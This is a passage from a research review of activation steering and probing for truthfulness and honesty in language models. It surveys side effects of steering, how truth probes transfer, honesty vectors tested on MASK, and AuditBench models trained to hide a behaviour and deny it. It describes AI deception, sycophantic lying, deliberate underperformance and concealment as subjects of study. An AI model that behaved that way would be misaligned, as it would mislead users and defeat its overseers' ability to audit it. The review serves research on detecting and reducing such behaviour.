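Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured the effects of increasing steering strength. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours: personality traits, personas such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, formatting habits, and undesirable behaviours such as deception and hallucination. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on 100 examples that elicited the behaviour and on 100 that elicited its opposite or a neutral reply. They added it at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

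As steering strength increased, the target behaviour became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. This loss of quality probably lowers the trait score too, since a judge can hardly find a personality trait in text that makes no sense.

Averaged over all 50 behaviours, coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for prompting with two different models. Bas and Novak don't state which steering strengths they averaged over. If they included the highest ones, which nobody would use, the loss of coherence and relevance at a sensible strength would be smaller than these averages suggest. The loss from steering for honesty alone may also differ from the average over all behaviours.

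Steering produced personality traits about as strongly as prompting the same model did (90.8 against 87.9), and likewise undesirable behaviours (71.3 against 69.4), but it did far worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. If so, a truthfulness vector could make a model more willing to give a true answer it already has, but couldn't give it knowledge of a fact it never learned. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because Bas and Novak used the same layer for every behaviour and the text for public figures also broke down early.

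Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to increase, and steering beat prompting on it by more than 60 points. This doesn't show that a vector can reduce hallucination equally well. A model can be wrong in many ways, so a vector that disturbs its recall of facts will cause some errors. Reducing hallucination requires the model to produce the right answer or detect that it doesn't have one.

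In the one case the researchers plot, the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed. A small sample leaves random differences in the average, and a higher strength multiplies them along with the intended direction.

### Eleven side effects compared with prompting

Coherence and relevance are only part of the cost, and Yang and colleagues set out to measure the rest. Their suite compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The targets are 500 general concepts, and honesty is not singled out. For each concept they had another model write 72 pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without. Eight evaluators then produce eleven measures of side effects:

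- fluency and relevance to the user's instruction
- knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, mathematics and the following of precise formatting instructions
- truthfulness on a two-option version of TruthfulQA
- two measures of social bias
- the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and the share of harmless ones it refuses

Each measure $j$ gives a loss $d_j$, the drop relative to the unsteered model as a fraction of the measure's full range. The composite score is the plain average:

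$$S = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j$$

No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without a larger composite loss. For methods with an adjustable strength, stronger expression generally came with larger losses. The best of the newer methods, A-PSR, learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength at each token. In the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with a composite loss of 0.12.

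The result doesn't depend on weighting the measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the small model and 92% for the larger one.

The composite still hides a good deal. If steering destroyed the fluency of every reply and left the other ten measures unchanged, the composite would be only 1/11, or 0.09. Five of the other measures rely on the probabilities of candidate answers, which may hold up after the text has fallen apart. The separate scores are more informative. Here are those for 50 concepts and English instructions, as changes from the unsteered model on the scale from 0 to 2, with each method at the strength that gave the best balance of concept, relevance and fluency:

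| Method | Concept, 2B | Relevance, 2B | Fluency, 2B | Concept, 9B | Relevance, 9B | Fluency, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| A-PSR | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Difference of means | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| Probe direction | +0.11 | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
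| HiDRA | +0.07 | −0.12 | −0.19 | +0.27 | −0.55 | −0.29 |

Steering the small model with the difference of means, the method behind most truthfulness vectors, reduced relevance and fluency by almost as much as it increased concept expression. Methods that learn their intervention by gradient descent generally did better. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because such training gives feedback about the resulting text, while a direction computed from averages does not limit what else changes.

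Some of the lost relevance comes from the task. The prompt that generated the training replies asked for the concept to be included even if the reply would not be fully coherent, so the vectors partly learned to bring a topic into answers where it doesn't belong. Truthful answers don't need to go off topic. The task doesn't explain all of the loss, though, because the prompting baseline had similar instructions and lost much less relevance.

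HiDRA, a method from June 2026, uses random projections to move activations into a space with more dimensions, where examples with and without the concept may be easier to separate, and steers there. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, its losses in relevance and fluency outweighed its gain in concept expression on both models. This shows that better separation of examples doesn't by itself preserve relevance and fluency. It doesn't refute claims about HiDRA's effect on truthfulness, because the comparison steered other concepts, at one layer and with one configuration.

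The losses were also larger outside the training conditions. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the vectors introduced the concept about as strongly as in English. But for the difference-of-means vector in the small model, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. In the larger model, the loss of relevance rose from 0.38 to 0.67. A developer who checks fluency only on prompts like those used to produce the vector will probably underestimate the damage.

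Prompting is a less complete solution for honesty than for these concepts, because in tests such as MASK the prompt itself pushes the model to mislead. Clark also reports preliminary evidence that steering kept working in cases where asking the model to play an honest or dishonest character led it to refuse or comment on the role.

### Truth scores as a side effect

The suite's eleven measures include TruthfulQA, so it records how steering towards an unrelated concept changes truth scores. Yang and colleagues plot the accuracy of every method at every strength but don't discuss these curves. They examine MMLU more closely because some weak vectors raised the small model's score. When they reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses, so the improvement depended on the direction of steering and was not a general benefit of slight disturbance.

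The same thing could happen with truth scores. Siu and colleagues found a large change of this kind when they removed the refusal direction from the activations, so that the models answered harmful requests. Scores on two tests that they group as "epistemic integrity" shifted by 6.6 percentage points, mostly for the better. One test is TruthfulQA with two options, and the other measures whether a model subtly changes a user's opinion when asked to reword it. The combined figure doesn't show which of the two improved, but removing refusal, which has no connection to truth, moved these scores more than the 3.1 points from steering against hallucination.

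A higher truth score is therefore not enough to show that a vector is a truthfulness vector. A useful control would be to steer with vectors for several unrelated concepts that damage ordinary text about as much as the candidate vector does, and count how often they raise the truth score as much.

### What steering against hallucination changes

*SteeringSafety* comes closest to measuring the side effects of truthfulness steering. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested each steered model on 18 datasets. Two of their steering targets were extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims supported by neither the prompt nor what the model learned, and intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text in the prompt. They measured extrinsic hallucination with factual questions from Wikipedia.

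Only extrinsic hallucination is closely related to truthfulness. One of the three tests for intrinsic hallucination gives the model a passage with false statements and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. A vector built partly from such examples steers the model to follow the prompt over its own knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of truthfulness.

Steering against hallucination had almost no effect on the factual questions in Gemma and Qwen. Two methods improved Llama's accuracy by roughly half, but even the best settings scored only about 15% on the validation questions. In Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average when both kinds of hallucination were counted.

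To measure side effects, Siu and colleagues took the change $\Delta_d$ on each dataset $d$ outside the target and computed the root mean square:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\Delta_d^2}$$

Squaring gives large swings more weight. Changes of 1, 1, 1 and 20 points produce a value of about 10, although their average is under 6. The researchers also split each value into a harmful and a beneficial part, whose squares add up to the square of the whole. For steering against hallucination, in percentage points:

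| Behaviour | Overall change | Harmful part | Beneficial part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Bias | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Social behaviours, such as sycophancy | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Commonsense moral judgement | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

Most of these changes are small, and Siu and colleagues conclude that successful steering against hallucination generally has minimal side effects. This may be partly because many of the vectors had almost no effect. Where there were changes, harm outweighed benefit in every row, including epistemic integrity, where a vector that made a model more truthful in general should have produced mainly gains.

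The table leaves out political opinions because the researchers don't treat a move to the left or right as harm or benefit, but these opinions changed much more than the results in the table. In a test that asks a model to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning statement, steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. Across models, hallucination steering caused shifts of up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Scores on a test of demographic stereotypes also varied widely in both models. The swings were largest without the KL filter.

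A user might not have noticed a change of opinion. The steered Llama models gave no valid answer to about two-thirds of the political questions, compared with 0.1% for Qwen. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the two answer letters, so part of the reported shift is in the probabilities of letters the models would not have written. Opinions may also be easy to shift because nothing in the question settles the answer, which leaves the two answers about equally likely.

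Siu and colleagues offer another explanation, which they present as a hypothesis. A model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles. Adding a vector $v$ at strength $\lambda$ then changes the model's reading along another concept's direction $u$ by

$$\lambda\,(v \cdot u)$$

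The change is zero only if the two directions are at right angles, and its sign depends on the angle between them in the particular model. That would fit the opposite political shifts in Gemma and Llama, but the experiments don't test this explanation, and no one has yet measured the angle between the hallucination vectors and a political direction in these models.

Off-target effects depend on the steering method as well as the target. In Llama, two vectors were meant to reduce extrinsic hallucination. The one from principal component analysis, which takes the direction along which the examples vary most, reduced intrinsic hallucination, while the one from Contrastive Activation Addition increased it.

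### How far researchers can limit the cost

The strongest evidence that steering can work with little loss of other abilities comes from the reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety*, where the average change was below 2 points for every target. The tests require only a single answer letter, so they don't show whether the model could still write a long argument. The longest replies in the study were 64 tokens, which leaves little room for repetition or drift to build up.

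Siu and colleagues also tested questions about documents of up to 32,000 tokens and found no change larger than 6.1 points. This is weak evidence about capability because the unsteered Llama model answered only 26.1% of the questions correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model had almost no accuracy to lose.

The KL filter reduces side effects. Without it, the effects on refusal and hallucination were stronger, but the off-target changes often more than doubled. The filter can also reject every layer, as it did for one method of removing refusal in Gemma.

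Conditional steering tries to avoid the trade-off by adding the vector only to some prompts. It compares the prompt's activation with a reference vector and steers if the cosine similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective of the three settings, and it changed other behaviour only slightly more. One conditional method cut a model's errors on contradictory passages by 54.5%. But when Llama was conditionally steered against intrinsic hallucination, it complied with some harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, showed much more explicit bias and did worse on moral judgements. The condition only determines which prompts are steered, so the vector has the same side effects on those prompts as it would without the condition.

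## Whether one truth direction works across subjects and kinds of lying

Developers derive a truthfulness vector from one set of examples, such as trivia questions or workplace confessions, but will want it to work on others. Ying and colleagues tested how well truth directions carry over, mostly by reading activations and in one smaller experiment by steering. They hypothesise that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, with some separating true from false for all kinds of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one. If so, a model may have a general direction even when a probe fails on a new subject, and it may have specialised directions as well.

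### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The study covers five kinds of truth:

- definitional (a triangle has three sides)
- empirical (Paris is the capital of France)
- logical (if a = b and b = c, then a = c)
- fictional (Peter Pan can fly)
- ethical (whether an action someone describes is wrong)

For the first four, another model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote true claims and made them false by adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information. This gave about 1,200 statements of each kind. The ethical statements came from an existing dataset. Each statement appears as the model's own reply, for instance to the request "Please tell me a fact."

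Ying and colleagues built the data on sycophantic lying in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice science or mathematics question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, this time with a short biography of an expert user who names a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the user's answer, count the reply as a lie.
4. Pair it with a reply to the same question and biography where the user names the answer that the model gave at first.

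The model agrees with the user in both halves of a pair, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B gave in to the user in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident in its first answer.

The other kind of lying is "expectation-inverted". The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie in this case, because the user asked for a false one. Under this unusual definition, a probe that detected literal truth perfectly would mislabel every one of these cases.

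### Where the probes carry over

The main probe reads layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, averaged over the reply's tokens. Its score is the AUROC (AUC), where 0.5 means guessing and 0 means always wrong.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. A probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four and on some earlier deception tests, covering insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play. These probes scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to call true statements false. But a single probe trained on all the data did about as well everywhere as the best specialised probes.

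The joint probe has to judge the same sentence differently depending on the prompt, so it may succeed partly by tracking whether the reply fits the request. A true reply fits a request for a fact, and a false reply fits a request for dishonesty, so a direction that tracked fit would separate both sets without tracking truth. It would not separate the sycophancy pairs, but a joint probe can combine several signals, and the experiments don't rule out that fit is one of them.

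The failure on sycophancy also has more than one possible cause. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which have not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on the four generated kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the later training makes models represent sycophancy less like other forms of untruth, and that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

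But the sycophancy questions are also harder than "Paris is the capital of France", and the reply only names an answer letter. A probe trained on simple sentences might miss such a wrong answer even without pressure from a user. Testing the probe on ordinary wrong answers to the same questions, with no user opinion in the prompt, would help separate the effect of lying from that of the format. The gap between base and chat models suggests that the format isn't the whole cause.

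### Why the angle between two probes misleads

Earlier studies found truth probes for different tasks to be nearly at right angles and took this as evidence for separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues object that the usual cosine similarity counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, although their data vary along fewer than 100. They weight each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

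$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. For example, if the probes are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the data has a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the ordinary cosine is −0.98, which makes the probes look like opposites. The covariance-weighted cosine is +0.98, because the second dimension hardly varies and the two probes give nearly the same output on every example.

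The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe that agrees with a nearly perfect probe will do well. Computing it requires a probe trained on the new kind of data, so developers can't use it to anticipate failures on a kind of lying for which nobody has examples.

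Steering still depends on the ordinary geometry. Adding (1, 10) to an activation moves it far along the second dimension, and adding (1, −10) moves it just as far the opposite way. So two probes can agree almost perfectly as detectors but have quite different effects as steering vectors.

### Separating general from specific directions by repeated projection

Training a probe on all the data is an easy way to look for a general direction. Finding one that works for a single kind of truth is harder, because a probe trained on one kind will also use whatever the kinds share. Ying and colleagues therefore remove the shared part first. Once they have a probe direction $v$ of length 1, they delete it from every activation:

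$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

No linear probe can then use $v$. They train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat. Each direction is removed before the next probe is trained, so all the directions are at right angles to one another.

Suppose activations had three numbers. The first is higher for true statements on every subject, the second only for true statements in geography, and the third only for true statements in arithmetic. A probe trained on both subjects finds the first number, and projecting it out turns an activation of (3, 1, 5) into (0, 1, 5). A geography probe trained afterwards can use only the second number, so it performs at chance on arithmetic.

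The researchers first extracted five general directions that work across all the data, then several shared by groups of datasets, and finally four specific to each kind of data. The general directions had high accuracy everywhere. Most of the specific ones had high accuracy on their own kind of data and were near chance on the rest, which shows that specific truth signals exist alongside the shared ones.

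The general directions are harder to interpret. Suppose a model represents truth along unrelated directions in geography and arithmetic. In geography, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while in arithmetic they are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) then gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1, so it is a perfect probe for both subjects even though it only sums two unrelated signals.

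Repeated projection partly tests whether subjects share a representation of truth. In this example, removing (1, 1) moves true geography statements to (0.5, −0.5) and true arithmetic statements to (−0.5, 0.5), so no second direction can work for both subjects. Ying and colleagues found five general directions in a row. That fits a shared representation, but it also fits many separate signals for each subject, and they found at least four for each. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy of the general directions.

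A second experiment looked for directions shared by some kinds of data but not all. It used LEACE, which removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict a given label while changing the activations as little as possible. After erasing one kind of truth, the researchers retrained the probes. Those for the other kinds still worked on their own data, so none of them depended on the erased signal. But they now carried over to some kinds and failed completely on others, depending on which kind had been erased. A model fitted to this pattern gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six kinds of data, rather than to one shared by all. The fitting procedure favours a small number of shared directions, so the exact numbers mean little, but the uneven failures were measured directly.

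### Steering along the general and the specific directions

The steering experiment used Llama-8B, although the main probing results come from the 70-billion-parameter model. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions from a checked version of the SimpleQA benchmark and paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, so a person's name competed with another person's name. For each question $q$ they measured

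$$\text{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

with and without steering. The intervention added a direction at layer 15 of 32, at the output of the multilayer perceptron, with a strength of −2. In the paper's data on lying, the lie is the positive class, so a negative strength presumably pushes away from falsehood.

Most of the domain-specific directions raised this difference slightly, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 and the sycophancy-specific one lowered it more. If the correct answer starts out four times as likely as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 raises its share of their combined probability from 80% to 80.8%, and a change of −0.07 lowers it to 78.9%.

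The effects were largest on the tenth of questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Where the model preferred the wrong answer, steering did almost nothing. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely and had little effect on the correct one, while the general direction made both more likely, especially the wrong one. Even the helpful directions therefore reinforced knowledge the model was already using rather than correcting its wrong answers.

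The sycophancy direction's harmful effect supports Ying and colleagues' explanation that variation related to sycophancy interferes with the general direction on factual questions. They also suggest that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, as in the invented example, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

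The experiment can't establish the second explanation, because none of its questions gave the model a reason to lie. A general direction might have no effect on trivia answers and still reduce lies told to please a user. Some of the specific directions came from sets of simple facts similar to the test questions. The general direction's data included sycophancy but apparently not expectation-inverted lying, so it also differed from the data behind the direction that worked everywhere in the larger model.

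These directions are also all probe weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found to steer much more weakly than the difference of means, so we would expect a weak effect even if the model had a general truth signal. A fairer test would use differences of means, at several strengths and with both signs.

### Negation, layers and harder statements

How far a truth direction carries over also depends on which layer of the model it comes from. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B. The simplest statements they used were like "The city of Paris is in France", followed by negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

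A probe trained on the plain statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so it nearly always scored false ones as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers it worked on both.

Splitting the truth signal into two parts explains the inversion. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation related to truth is then

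$$\tau\, g + \tau p\, q$$

where $g$ is a direction for truth in general and $q$ is one that flips when the sentence contains "not". Plain statements lie along $\tau(g + q)$ and negated ones along $\tau(g - q)$. If $g$ and $q$ are at right angles, a probe pointing along $g + q$ separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to

$$\lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert q \rVert^2$$

which is negative whenever $q$ is the longer of the two. At layer 7, the direction that flips explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and after that the general direction took over. In the early layers, the model may register little more than whether the city and the country belong together. For plain statements that is the same as being true, and for negated ones it is the opposite.

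Poulis and colleagues did not steer any model, but the formula implies that a vector built from plain true and false statements at an early layer should push the model the wrong way on negated ones. That reversal would have a known cause, and researchers could test for it by sorting anti-steerable questions by whether they contain a negation. The five kinds of truth in the spectrum study are poorly suited to this test because Gemini-3-Pro made some true claims false by adding "not". Judging by the description of the data, the negated claims there were false, so the probes never had to classify a true negated claim.

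Truth probes also transferred poorly from simpler statements to harder ones. Truth became readable early for simple facts, much later for arithmetic, and also late for statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the first probe missed information that was present. Probes for sums with one operation did badly on sums with two and worse on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, which may partly explain these results.

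Truth directions also depended on the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements. Such instructions sometimes helped probes transfer. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic carried over only weakly to simple facts without an instruction but scored 0.96 with one.

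### One honesty vector and six kinds of pressure

The best evidence that one direction works broadly comes from steering models toward honesty, rather than from detecting truth. MASK tests whether a model under pressure to lie contradicts what it says without that pressure, and it covers six kinds of scenario. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B on all six with a single direction taken from 50 workplace confessions. They chose the layer and strength using their own test of concealed mistakes, not MASK.

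They compared three ways of applying the direction. The first adds the same push to every token. The other two leave a token alone unless its position $\rho$ along the direction is below a boundary $m$. The target method moves such a token to a fixed point $s$ on the honest side, and the mirror method reflects it across the boundary:

$$\rho' = s \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho' = \rho + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)$$

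With the boundary at 0 and $\alpha = 4$, the setting they used, the mirror method moves a token from −1 to 7 and a token from −0.1 to 0.7, so tokens near the boundary barely move. The target method sends both to the same place. Results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| | Honesty on their own test (0–100) | Coherence on that test (0–100) | Honest on MASK (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
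| Same push for every token | 75 | 89 | 77.1 | about 69 |
| Target method | 77 | 87 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 75.5 | 78.9 |

On the paper's own test, the unsteered model followed an instruction to deflect. When instructed to be honest, it scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence, so steering recovered much of the honesty but lost 6 to 8 points of coherence. A second language model scored the replies to the workplace scenarios at the same settings. The paper gives no coherence scores for the answers on MASK.

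The target method had the best MASK score but also lost 16 points on the knowledge test. Herbster and colleagues attribute the loss to ordinary tokens, many of which fall on the dishonest side of the boundary in this model, so the method pushes them too. It also pushes them far, because the target at the chosen setting is 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest reply. That standard deviation is for whole-reply averages, which vary less than single tokens do.

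Lost knowledge doesn't explain the gain in honesty, however. The mirror method lowered the MMLU score by only about three points but raised the MASK score by 22 points. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method raised the MASK score from 63.2% to 78.4% and lowered the knowledge score by less than one point.

The smaller gains on invented statistics are consistent with a direction that works better for some kinds of lying than others. A vector that mainly makes a model report facts it has learned, such as the poverty rate, would help less when a user asks for an impressive figure that doesn't exist, because the model can then be honest only by declining to make one up.

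The results also depended heavily on which tokens Herbster and colleagues steered. When they steered only the tokens the model generated, and not the prompt, the target method's honesty score on their own test fell from 77 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the influence of the dishonest instructions before the model starts to answer. If so, steering that works across MASK could be working partly by weakening a range of instructions to deceive, since MASK also creates its pressure through prompts.

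Two of their other tests involve dishonesty that came from training. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering with the original vector by the target method raised it to 79.4%. The same vector helped less with the model's other faults. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions had risen from 0 to 40.7%, and steering reduced it only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

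The other test, AuditBench, uses models that researchers trained to hide a behaviour and to deny it when asked. An investigating agent uncovered the behaviour in about 42% to 44% of cases without steering and in 83% to 91% with the new vector. With the honesty vector that came with the benchmark, the rate was 35% to 39%, slightly worse than without steering. Herbster and colleagues changed both the example data and the steering method, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference between the two honesty vectors.

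### Spreading the push across layers

Smaller models give a less favourable picture. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, from December 2025, covers seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers computed a direction at each layer from pairs of honest and dishonest examples, taking the axis along which the differences within pairs vary most. They then steered many layers at once, with a strength that follows a bell curve:

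$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $\mu$ the centre of the curve and $\sigma$ its width. In a 32-layer model, a centre at layer 16 and a width of 4 would give layer 16 full strength, layers 12 and 20 about 61%, and layers 8 and 24 about 14%.

Bell-curve steering raised MASK scores by 14 points on Mistral-7B and 17 points on Llama-3.1-8B. On the two Qwen models that single-layer steering had made less honest, scores rose from 27.0% to 33.9% and from 23.4% to 30.1%. Single-layer steering did clearly better on Mistral, with 40.7% against 32.9%. The bell curve beat single-layer steering on six of seven models according to the abstract, but on five according to the conclusion.

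In the two models the researchers checked, the bell curve also did better than spreading the same total strength evenly, at random or over a block of layers. One possible reason is that different kinds of truth become readable at different depths, as Poulis and colleagues found, so pushing at several layers reaches more of them. Scores for each of the six kinds of MASK scenario would help test this, but the study gives only averages.

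The reported gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and then apparently reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. They also picked the layer and strength for single-layer steering on examples from the same test, yet steering with an honesty direction at one layer still did harm on two models. This makes the method's failures on Qwen more telling.

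The best single layer for honesty steering in Llama-3.1-8B was layer 10, which is also the end of the range where truth probes invert on negated statements in that model. If both studies number layers the same way, steering worked best at a layer where the model's general truth signal had not yet stabilized. Honesty steering may therefore act on something other than the direction a truth probe reads.

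### Models that researchers trained to lie

MASK uses prompts to get models to lie. To cover other sources of lying, researchers at Anthropic built a set of models that lie in different settings. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making these models honest. The best were fine-tuning on general examples against deception and using prompts that encourage honesty. Herbster and colleagues cite this study as finding that steering increases honesty only weakly, and compare its 15% reduction in dishonesty with their own 60% reduction on MASK. They attribute the difference to better example data and a search for the best layer. The AuditBench result makes that plausible, but the two figures come from different experiments.

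Results on models trained to lie may also reveal little about lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that testing a lie detector requires models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and report that existing trained models often fail this requirement. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the phrase without any belief about the sky. If an honesty vector left that model's answer unchanged, the vector would not have failed, because the model would have no hidden belief to report. Cooney and colleagues built 13 reasoning models and checked their hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning.

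Marks, Nanda and their co-authors (2026) use Qwen3 models, whose developer trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects, rather than models made dishonest for an experiment. Without being prompted to lie, the models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, but they sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge. If a vector derived from workplace confessions also restored correct answers on these subjects, that would be good evidence of breadth, because the prompt contains no dishonest instruction for the vector to weaken.

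## What steering results can show about a single honesty mechanism

A vector built from 50 workplace confessions made a model more honest on MASK and in Among Us. Results like these are the main reason to think that a model might have one honesty mechanism. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Adding the vector raises the model's truthfulness or honesty scores.
2. The rise is a change in honesty, and not in answer format or caution.
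3. The rise holds across inputs and domains.
4. The best explanation is one mechanism that the model itself uses.

Experiments can test the first three directly. The last is a judgement about which of the rival explanations fits best.

### Whether the scores rise

There is good evidence that steering raises truthfulness and honesty scores. ITI raised them on small models in 2023, and Herbster and colleagues gained 22 to 28 points on MASK with a 70-billion-parameter model. The gain depends on the steering strength. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steered an AI agent only when a detector found signs of an upcoming lie in its activations. Half of the runs were honest without steering, and the honest share peaked at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5, the share of dishonest runs fell further but more runs ended in an invalid outcome, so a researcher who looked only at dishonesty would have chosen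 too high a strength.

### Whether the rise is a change in honesty

Refusals and hedges can raise a truthfulness score, and so can a preference for one answer letter if most of the true answers carry that letter. The score might also rise because lies are less stable than honest answers. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that deceptive answers flip more easily than honest ones when researchers paraphrase the question, sample the answer again or add noise to the activations. The paper's hypothesis is that deception occupies narrower regions of activation space. If so, almost any large enough change to the activations would make a model lie less, whatever its direction.

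Luikham's experiment on Llama-3.1-70B in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Each system prompt described a scenario and a fact, and the user then asked about the fact. Some prompts told the model to deceive or to be honest. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and Luikham counted any deception that followed as spontaneous. Luikham built difference-of-means vectors from both kinds of prompt and added them at layers 19 to 32.

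In the spontaneous scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated something, steering away from fabrication made 96.6% of replies honest with the vector from instructed prompts and 86.2% with the vector from spontaneous ones. Six random vectors made 35% of replies honest on average. The sample is small, since the two higher percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, but about a third of the apparent effect needed no honesty direction.

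Fragility can't explain why the vector from instructed prompts, applied with the opposite sign, raised the average fabrication score in spontaneous scenarios from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. If lying is the unstable state, a random disturbance should make the model lie less.

Luikham also reports evidence against caution as the explanation. Half of the experiment tested omission, where the model leaves out the fact the user needs. A vector that made the model more guarded should increase omission, but steering away from deception cut the omission score in spontaneous scenarios from 49.7 to 17.4. That vector came from examples of omission, so the result shows that a vector can make a model disclose more, but not that a vector built from TruthfulQA answers does.

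The question is still open for MASK, because part of the gain may come from evasive replies. A gain on MASK should also be compared with the effect of random vectors of the same length, because such vectors removed many lies in Luikham's test.

### Whether the rise holds across inputs and domains

The premise fails across inputs for the vectors that researchers have examined question by question. Every behaviour that Tan and colleagues tested, including TruthfulQA, had anti-steerable inputs. The best reply is that those vectors were crude and the models small, and that nobody has published the same breakdown for the vector that did well on MASK.

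The evidence for a single honesty mechanism is better across domains. Luikham's vectors carried over between instructed and spontaneous deception in both directions. The table shows average deception scores on a scale of 0 to 100. For instructed deception, steering away from deception was tested on prompts that told the model to deceive, and steering towards it was tested on prompts that told the model to be honest.

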